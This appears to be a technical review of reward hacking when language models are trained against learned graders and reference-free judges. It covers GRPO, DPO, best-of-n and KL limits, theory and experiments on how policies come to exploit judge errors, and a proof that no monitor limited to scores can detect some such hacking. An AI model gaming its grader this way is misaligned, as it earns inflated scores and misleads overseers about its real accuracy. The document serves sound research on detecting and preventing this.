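# Reward hacking of learned graders and automated judges trained against without visible reference answers

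## Policies, graders and hidden reference labels

Developers often train a language model on scores that another model gives to its responses. Reward hacking happens when the trained model raises its score by exploiting the scoring model's mistakes instead of answering better. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school maths problems. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the answer key stayed at about 20%.

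Zhou could see the two figures diverge only because an answer key existed and had not been used in training. Much of the evidence on reward hacking comes from experiments built this way.

### The training loop

The model in training is the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and sampling draws responses according to those probabilities. The grader is whatever model supplies the training score, which researchers call the proxy score because it stands in for quality. One round of reinforcement learning runs as follows:

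1. The training program picks a batch of prompts.
2. The policy samples several responses to each prompt.
3. The grader scores every response.
4. An optimiser adjusts the policy's weights, so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less.

The next round samples from the adjusted policy. No step compares the score with the truth. The responses also change during training, so after several hundred rounds the grader may be scoring text very different from anything its makers tested it on.

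Grading takes a lot of compute, which is one reason people settle for weak graders. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 rounds, or about 120 hours. A grader that reasons before it scores needed as many machines as the policy.

### Optimisers, and how far they move the policy

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and the grader gives response $i$ the score $r_i$. With $\bar{r}$ for the group's average score and $d$ for the standard deviation of its scores, the response's advantage is

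$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a judge accepts four responses out of eight, scoring them 1 and the rest 0. Each accepted response then has an advantage of +1. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that response gets about +2.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose scores hardly vary. If the only answer the judge accepts on a hard question is wrong, that answer therefore changes the policy more than a correct answer to an easier question does. When all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt's scores have no effect on the policy.

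Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works on pairs of responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$. Let $\pi$ be the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting policy, and let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give to a response $y$. A positive $h(y)$ means that training has made the response more probable. DPO minimises

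$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The update raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The original method used human preferences, but a judge can supply the pairs just as well. In Zhou's runs the policy wrote four answers per question, and an answer that the judge accepted became the preferred member of a pair with one that it rejected.

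In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy samples $n$ responses and the grader picks the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Researchers use it to optimize against a grader because it takes little compute, and a larger $n$ selects more strongly for responses that the grader scores highly.

To say how far any of these methods has moved a policy, most studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

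$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence from the starting policy is the average increase, since training began, in the log probability of the trained policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy has not changed. Many training runs subtract a multiple of it from the score. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

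The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this formula as an upper bound rather than an equality, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows cases where the true divergence levels off below it. A policy with only a handful of likely responses cannot move far, however many responses are sampled. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar change in quality. KL can therefore order the checkpoints of one method but is a poor way to compare two methods.

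### Kinds of grader

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a response, without giving reasons. It is trained on comparisons in which people, or another model, choose the response they prefer from a pair. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov and colleagues set out, the probability that response $y_1$ is preferred to response $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$, where $r$ is the score. Training picks the scores that make the recorded preferences most likely. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

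A judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to score or accept a response. A reference-free judge receives only the question and the response. Zhou's judge returned a score, and a response was accepted if it scored 0.5 or higher. Liu and colleagues asked their judge for a whole number from 0 to 9, then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which gives a finer signal than a single digit.

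The same judge can accept far fewer wrong answers when it is given the correct one. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells. The open model Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of wrong answers with the answer key and 45.7% without it. Judges with reference answers still make mistakes, mostly by being too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted 5 lenient and 66 strict grading errors across 624 answers to open-ended questions, and most of the strict errors occurred where the reference answers were incomplete.

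Rubric judges serve tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the score as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{k:\, w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

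where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that it holds. Negative weights mark faults, and a response earns those points by avoiding them. Take a rubric with weights 5, 3 and −2. A response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that such scores are easier to interpret and control than a reward model's single number. That is true as far as it goes, but a rubric adds its own source of error: the judge may mark every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters.

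### Who the label is hidden from

A hidden reference label is a trusted answer or verdict that the policy never receives. The conclusions we can draw from an experiment depend on whether the grader has the label.

In ordinary training on maths problems, the grader has the reference label. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which a checker compares each sampled answer with the reference solution and the policy receives only the resulting reward. Such a run is a useful control because it shows what the policy can learn from a nearly correct score. But it cannot expose faults in its own answer key or matching rule, because the same comparison determines both the score and what counts as correct. If the checker rejects "0.5" where the key has "1/2", the run records a correct answer as wrong.

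Other experiments hide the label from both the policy and the grader and use it only for auditing. Zhou's "hidden anchor" is an exact match on the final answer that is never included in a prompt or used in an update. If the judge's pass rate rises but the match rate does not, the judge is over-reporting success. Open-ended tasks have no answer to match, so researchers use a gold grader, a stronger model or panel, as a substitute for the truth. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models from different developers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the policy's responses every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family. Both papers warn that their gold graders are not ground truth. Liu and colleagues ended up with policies whose responses fooled the gold grader as well.

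A grader can also be trained to predict the hidden label. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, score responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a judge that predicted $\hat{s}$ when the hidden score was $s$ received a reward of $1 - (\hat{s} - s)^2/81$, or −1 for an invalid score. They then used the finished judges to train policies on new prompts, and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b. Because the same gold grader was used for both the judges and the policies, they could test whether a judge that predicts labels well also provides a good training signal. They found that agreement on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how good a training signal a judge would provide.

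A grader can also game its own reward during training. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a solver and a verifier together and rewards the verifier for matching the true result, 0 or 1. The verifier learned to give every solution a safe 0.5 unless the reward was limited to scores within 0.2 of the truth. The solver could also end up writing empty solutions, which are easy to judge, if the verifier trained on pairs of wrong solutions.

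### Counting a grader's errors

The basic measurement using hidden labels is a count. The table applies the error rates Zhou measured before and after training to a hypothetical 1,000 answers, 200 of them correct.

| | Correct answers accepted (of 200) | Wrong answers accepted (of 800) | All accepted (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 193 | 521 | 714 |
| After training | 193 | 725 | 918 |

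The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which is 193/200, or about 0.97, in both rows. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which rises from 0.65 to 0.91. Discrimination, written $J$, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdict is unrelated to correctness, and negative if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones. Here $J$ falls from 0.31 to 0.06, so the judge's verdict loses almost all its value.

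The score-truth gap, the proxy score minus the true accuracy on the same responses, grows from 0.51 to 0.72 in the table. The gap depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Qwen3-14B graded with the answer key and reported an accuracy of 25.2% when the true figure was 20.4%, even though it rejected 16.6% of correct answers and accepted only 10.3% of wrong ones. Wrong answers were so much more common that the ones it accepted outnumbered the correct ones it rejected.

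Published error rates need careful reading because their denominators differ. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives and 82.9% agreement with the panel for GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics. These add up to 100%, so the 10.3% is a share of all criteria checked, and the judge must have wrongly credited a higher share of the unmet criteria.

### Bias, noise, over-optimisation and hacking

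Some scoring errors do no harm to training. If a judge gives every response one extra point, GRPO removes this fixed bias by subtracting the group mean, and best-of-n and DPO are unaffected because they use only the order of the scores. The bias still appears in the score-truth gap, so a single measurement of the gap is weak evidence of hacking, and tracking how it changes during training is more informative.

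Random noise also leaves the policy nothing to exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines it as error that, given the true verdict, doesn't depend on the question or the response, as when a program flips 20% of rewards at random. Its error rates stay constant through training. The paper contrasts it with systematic error, which depends on what the response contains, such as a keyword or a number close to the right one. The rates of systematic error can shift during training because the policy can learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

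A rising false-positive rate therefore suggests exploitation but doesn't prove it, because better models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a reference-free judge caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, though none had been trained against the judge. Zhou controlled for this by repeating the training on the same data and with the same algorithm, but with exact match as the reward. The gap then moved by less than 0.01.

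Over-optimisation, as Gao and colleagues use the word, is training or selection so strong that it hurts the true objective. The proxy score keeps rising, while true quality rises at first and then falls. Reward hacking instead describes why the score went up: the policy's responses came to trigger the grader's errors. It implies no intent, since the optimiser reinforces whatever scored well. The two often occur together, but Zhou's maths run is hacking without over-optimisation in the strict sense, because accuracy never rose in the first place.

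## What theory predicts when a policy is trained on an imperfect score

If a grader's errors are plain noise, theory predicts that the quality of a policy trained on its scores will keep rising, though more slowly than the scores. Quality can decline only if the errors have more structure than plain noise.

### Selection on noise

Let $X$ be the true quality of a response and $Z$ the grader's error, so that the proxy score is $X + Z$. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with score $u$ is

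$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = u] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}\,\big(u - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so a response that scores one point above average is better than average, but by less than a point. Researchers call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people try to optimize it.

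Suppose quality and error both have a variance of 1. Best-of-16 then picks a response whose score is about 2.5 above average and whose quality is about 1.25 above average. For best-of-1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so the gap between score and quality nearly doubles, as does the gain in quality. Stronger selection cannot lower expected quality, because the fraction of the score gain that reflects quality is never negative. If quality falls during training, the grader's errors were not independent normal noise.

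### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined what happens when huge errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality (the proof needs a slightly stronger condition on the tail), while quality has a much lighter tail. As the selection threshold rises, the expected quality of the responses above it approaches that of an average response, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary response.

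Even with a KL penalty, a policy's mean score can rise without its typical response getting better. Suppose the starting policy's chance of scoring above $x$ is $1/x^3$. A trained policy could score above a million on one response in 100,000 and leave the rest almost unchanged. Its mean score would rise by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only about 0.0003, and its typical response would be no better than before.

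The result requires scores without an upper limit, so a judge that accepts or rejects, or gives marks from 0 to 9, cannot produce it. Reward models could, but the two open ones that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 model-written texts. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found little. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in mean score, with a KL divergence of about 13.

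Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided quality itself has no upper limit. Yet quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality depend on each other. In one of their examples, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The grader's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on responses within one unit of average quality, and it makes no errors on the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the grader looks unbiased. But the most extreme scores come almost entirely from responses of middling quality, and selecting for high scores can never raise expected quality by more than one unit.

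### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how good a proxy must be if improving it is never to do harm. Take a true reward $R$, a proxy $\tilde{R}$ and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde{R}] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\tilde{R}] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R]$$

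Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. A robot that cleans only the attic has a higher proxy score, 1, but a lower true reward, also 1.

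Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that can randomise, a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable as a pair only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. A language model is a randomising policy, so the result suggests that almost any real grader can be hacked.

If a judge accepts every correct answer with probability $T$ and every wrong answer with probability $F$, a policy with accuracy $A$ has an expected score of $F + JA$, where $J = T - F$. When $J$ is positive, this score ranks policies exactly as accuracy does, even though the judge is imperfect. This is no longer guaranteed if the judge is more likely to accept some wrong answers than others.

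A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if it misorders any pair of policies, even a pair that training would never move between. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a narrower test. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

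### GRPO with fixed error rates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what GRPO does with a judge whose acceptance rates, $T$ for correct answers and $F$ for wrong ones, never change. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. The average score is $q = T - Jp$, and because every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $d = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the mean advantages are

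$$\text{correct: } \frac{T - q}{d} = \frac{Jp}{d} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{F - q}{d} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{d}$$

Correct answers are ahead by $J/d$. To turn this into motion, the authors write $p$ as a logistic function of a single parameter. A gradient step changes the parameter by $p(1-p)$ times the difference in advantage, and the change in the parameter moves $p$ by another factor of $p(1-p)$. With learning rate $\eta$, the rate of change of $p$ is

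$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{d}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Apart from the minus sign and $J$, everything on the right-hand side is positive. If $J > 0$, accuracy rises towards 100%. If $J = 0$, it only drifts with sampling noise. If $J < 0$, it falls towards 0%. The policy must start with some chance of being right and some chance of being wrong, since $p$ cannot move from 0 or 1. As long as $J$ is positive, noise in the score changes how long training takes but not where it ends. Halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps.

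Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, and randomly flipped unit-test verdicts at chosen error rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
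| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The boundary is where the theory predicts. The model hardly changed at $J = 0$ but lost nearly all of its performance at $J = -0.1$, a larger loss than one would expect from such a small negative value. The authors suspect that failing models wrote longer programs, which hit the length limit and scored zero, adding more false negatives.

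The two runs at $J = 0.3$ differ because the equation also depends on $d$. At the starting accuracy, $d$ is about 0.19 for the judge that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives, so the false-negative run should start out more than twice as fast. The experiment stopped too early to show whether noisy runs eventually catch up with the clean one.

A KL penalty changes the end point of training, because the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting policy. For positive $J$, the final error rate is between zero and its starting value, and a weaker signal leaves it closer to the starting value. With a penalty, random noise therefore lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training.

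### When errors depend on the response

The derivation gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that a judge faces three kinds of answer:

| | Share before training | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30% | 90% |
| Plain wrong answers | 69.9% | 20% |
| One rare kind of wrong answer | 0.1% | 100% |

The judge looks respectable. It accepts about 20% of wrong answers overall, and $J$ is 0.70.

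A simple model of training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(s \times \text{acceptance rate})$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $s$ measures how strongly training has optimised for acceptance. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) notes that this is the standard solution for a policy that maximises its score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, with $s = 1/\beta$. The table shows how the policy changes as $s$ grows.

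| $s$ | Accuracy | Judged score | False-positive rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 41.1% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 92.9% | 85.5% | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 10.6 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 57 | 50% | 95.0% | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 80 | 9.1% | 99.1% | 1.00 | −0.10 |

At first, plain wrong answers become less common relative to both other kinds, and accuracy rises quickly. By $s = 10.6$ few wrong answers are left, and seven out of eight of those are the rare kind that always passes. From then on, this exploit replaces correct answers, but slowly, because correct answers pass 90% of the time and the exploit's advantage is only ten percentage points.

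The sign of $J$ still gives the direction at every moment. In this model accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{ds} = A(1 - A)\,J$$

where $J$ is measured on the policy's current answers. Accuracy therefore peaks exactly where $J$ reaches zero. The judged score, meanwhile, cannot fall. Its rate of change is the variance of the acceptance rate across the policy's answers, which is never negative.

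At the peak, the judged score is nine points below true accuracy because the judge still rejects a tenth of the correct answers, so the gap between them is not a warning sign either. Later the judged score is far above true accuracy, though the gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers.

Compare this with a judge that accepts each wrong answer with probability 20.1%. Before training, its true-positive rate, false-positive rate and $J$ are the same as the first judge's, but under the same reweighting the policy's accuracy climbs to 100% and stays there. A static error rate therefore doesn't determine the outcome. The two judges would also be hard to tell apart in an audit, because a sample of 1,000 starting answers would contain about one exploit. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that some runs with planted errors collapsed even though the false-positive rate was very low at the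 start.

### What delays or prevents the decline

Accuracy declines later if the exploit starts out rarer. If the exploit's starting share is $h$, accuracy falls to half at about $s = 10 \ln(0.3/h)$. Making the exploit ten times rarer moves that point from $s = 57$ to $s = 80$. Under this formula, only a starting share of zero prevents the decline.

Exploration matters more in practice than the formula suggests, because the formula reweights answers that the policy may never have sampled, and training can reinforce only sampled answers. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples, but in about 40% of batches of 512. An answer with a probability of one in a million has a roughly even chance of never appearing in 1,400 such batches.

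Late in training, even a sampled exploit is not always reinforced. If the other seven answers in its group are correct and the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero. The exploit is reinforced only when the judge wrongly rejects at least one of the seven, which happens in about half of such groups if the judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time.

For the exploit to win, it must also pass more often than correct answers do. Li and colleagues stress that under exponential reweighting, two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds. If the judge accepted all correct answers, they would stay 300 times as common as the exploit, and accuracy would level off at 99.7%. In this model, the exploit wins because the judge rejects some correct answers.

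A KL limit can stop the policy before accuracy starts to decline. Since $s = 1/\beta$, any $\beta$ above about 0.094 keeps the policy short of the peak. The KL divergence from the starting policy is about 1.2 at the peak, 3.4 when accuracy is down to half, and 6.1 at $s = 80$. A cap near 1.2 would be ideal here, but one can find that number only from the accuracy, not from the judged score.

The update rule also affects how quickly the exploit spreads. Once only correct answers and the exploit are left, exponential reweighting raises the log-odds of the exploit at a constant rate of 0.1. A plain policy gradient with a separate parameter for each answer raises them at a rate of $0.2h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the exploit's current share, so the rate is close to zero when the exploit is rare. Real language models share parameters across answers, which can make hacking much less or much more likely.

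### Theories of exploitable errors

In their October 2026 survey, which covers work up to September, Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is that no mean-field analysis like the one by Rad and colleagues exists for exploitable errors under group-relative updates. A mean-field analysis tracks average behaviour and ignores sampling noise. Two papers that the survey does not include partly fill this gap.

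Li and colleagues studied policies that use the same weights for many prompts. If the judge accepts a particular wrong answer on one prompt, the update makes that answer more likely on other prompts too. Updates on prompts where the judge rejects it make it less likely. An exploit should therefore become more common if it works on almost all prompts and less common if it works on only a few.

They tested this with a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, where they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Each problem had one wrong answer that the checker accepted, so the false-positive rate was the same in every condition. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, this was 2.5% when each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, and 16% when a single wrong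 answer worked on all 64. True accuracy was 97% and 84%, respectively. When they gave every problem its own parameters, the difference disappeared.

The 16% average is unreliable because one of the ten runs ended at 56%, and the median was 11%, below the starting level. The result also depended heavily on the learning rate. When it was three times higher, the universal exploit grew in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. The finding that sharing matters is firmer than any prediction of whether a given exploit will grow. Sharing also matters when repairing the checker, since two repairs that removed equally many errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

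Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, took a more general approach. They assume a grader that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let $P$ be the probability that the grader accepts an answer and $H$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is $P(1-H)$, and it changes at the rate

$$(1-H)\,\dot{P} - P\,\dot{H}$$

Training raises $P$, but correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing $H$ outweighs that gain. The growth of $H$ can be split into two forces. One is proportional to $H$, because answers that already earn much of the reward shape much of the update, so hacking can lead to more hacking. The other can speed or slow the growth of $H$, depending on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones.

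The result can therefore depend on the starting value of $H$. In a simulation that began with $H$ at 0.1, score and correctness improved together. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell from the start.

Moya and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen2-0.5B, using a task that required replacing a string of digits according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Correct answers and hacks always earned the full reward, so exponential reweighting would have kept them equally likely, with accuracy near 50%. Equal acceptance rates therefore protect correct answers in the three-answer example, but not necessarily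 in a real network.

Neither paper's theory fully covers GRPO. Both derive their equations for a plain gradient, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and use GRPO only in experiments.

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on detection. For any training run in which some accepted answers are wrong, there is a possible second run with the same grader in which all accepted answers are right. The prompts, answers, scores and gradients follow exactly the same distribution in both, so no monitor limited to this record can tell the runs apart. The proof assumes that nothing else is known about which answers are correct. A person who reads the answers and notices that they are empty has information that the scores do not contain.

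## Reward-model over-optimisation in preference tuning

Asking people to rate responses at every stage of training is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people, which let them measure over-optimisation systematically. Many later studies of preference tuning copy their design.

### The gold-model experiment

The gold grader was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n, with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, or proximal policy optimisation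 (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They scored the resulting responses with the gold grader.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten samples, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When given a hundred samples, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average gold score over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

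Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average score to zero. These formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, not from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold for very small $d$, because its slope goes to infinity as $d$ approaches zero.

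Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best-of-n curve falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 7.4 times.

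The table works out a best-of-n curve for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. These coefficients are invented.

| Samples ($n$) | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Ten samples give 83% of the possible gain. Increasing the number to 147 adds 0.17, but increasing it further to 60,000 loses twice that amount.

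Gao and colleagues suggest that regressional Goodhart accounts for part of the gap between the proxy score and the $\alpha$ term. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term, and therefore the decline, to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

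### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement-learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ was lower for larger ones. The formula is sensitive to small changes in $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.4 to 1.8.

More training data also helped, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Repeating the data helped much less than collecting more. The validation loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

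Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. It did not seem to exploit the reward model faster, since both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. The penalised runs followed the same gold curve and settled at an earlier point on it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty.

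Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when one plots the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, help explain why the KL plots differ so much. They calculated the largest possible gain in reward at each KL divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. Training evidently changes a policy in many ways that do not raise its score.

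### The same curve in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality still rises and then falls. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. They also tested two variants of DPO: IPO, which replaces its logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss.

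Under loose KL limits, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, which is close to the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't show which formula describes it.

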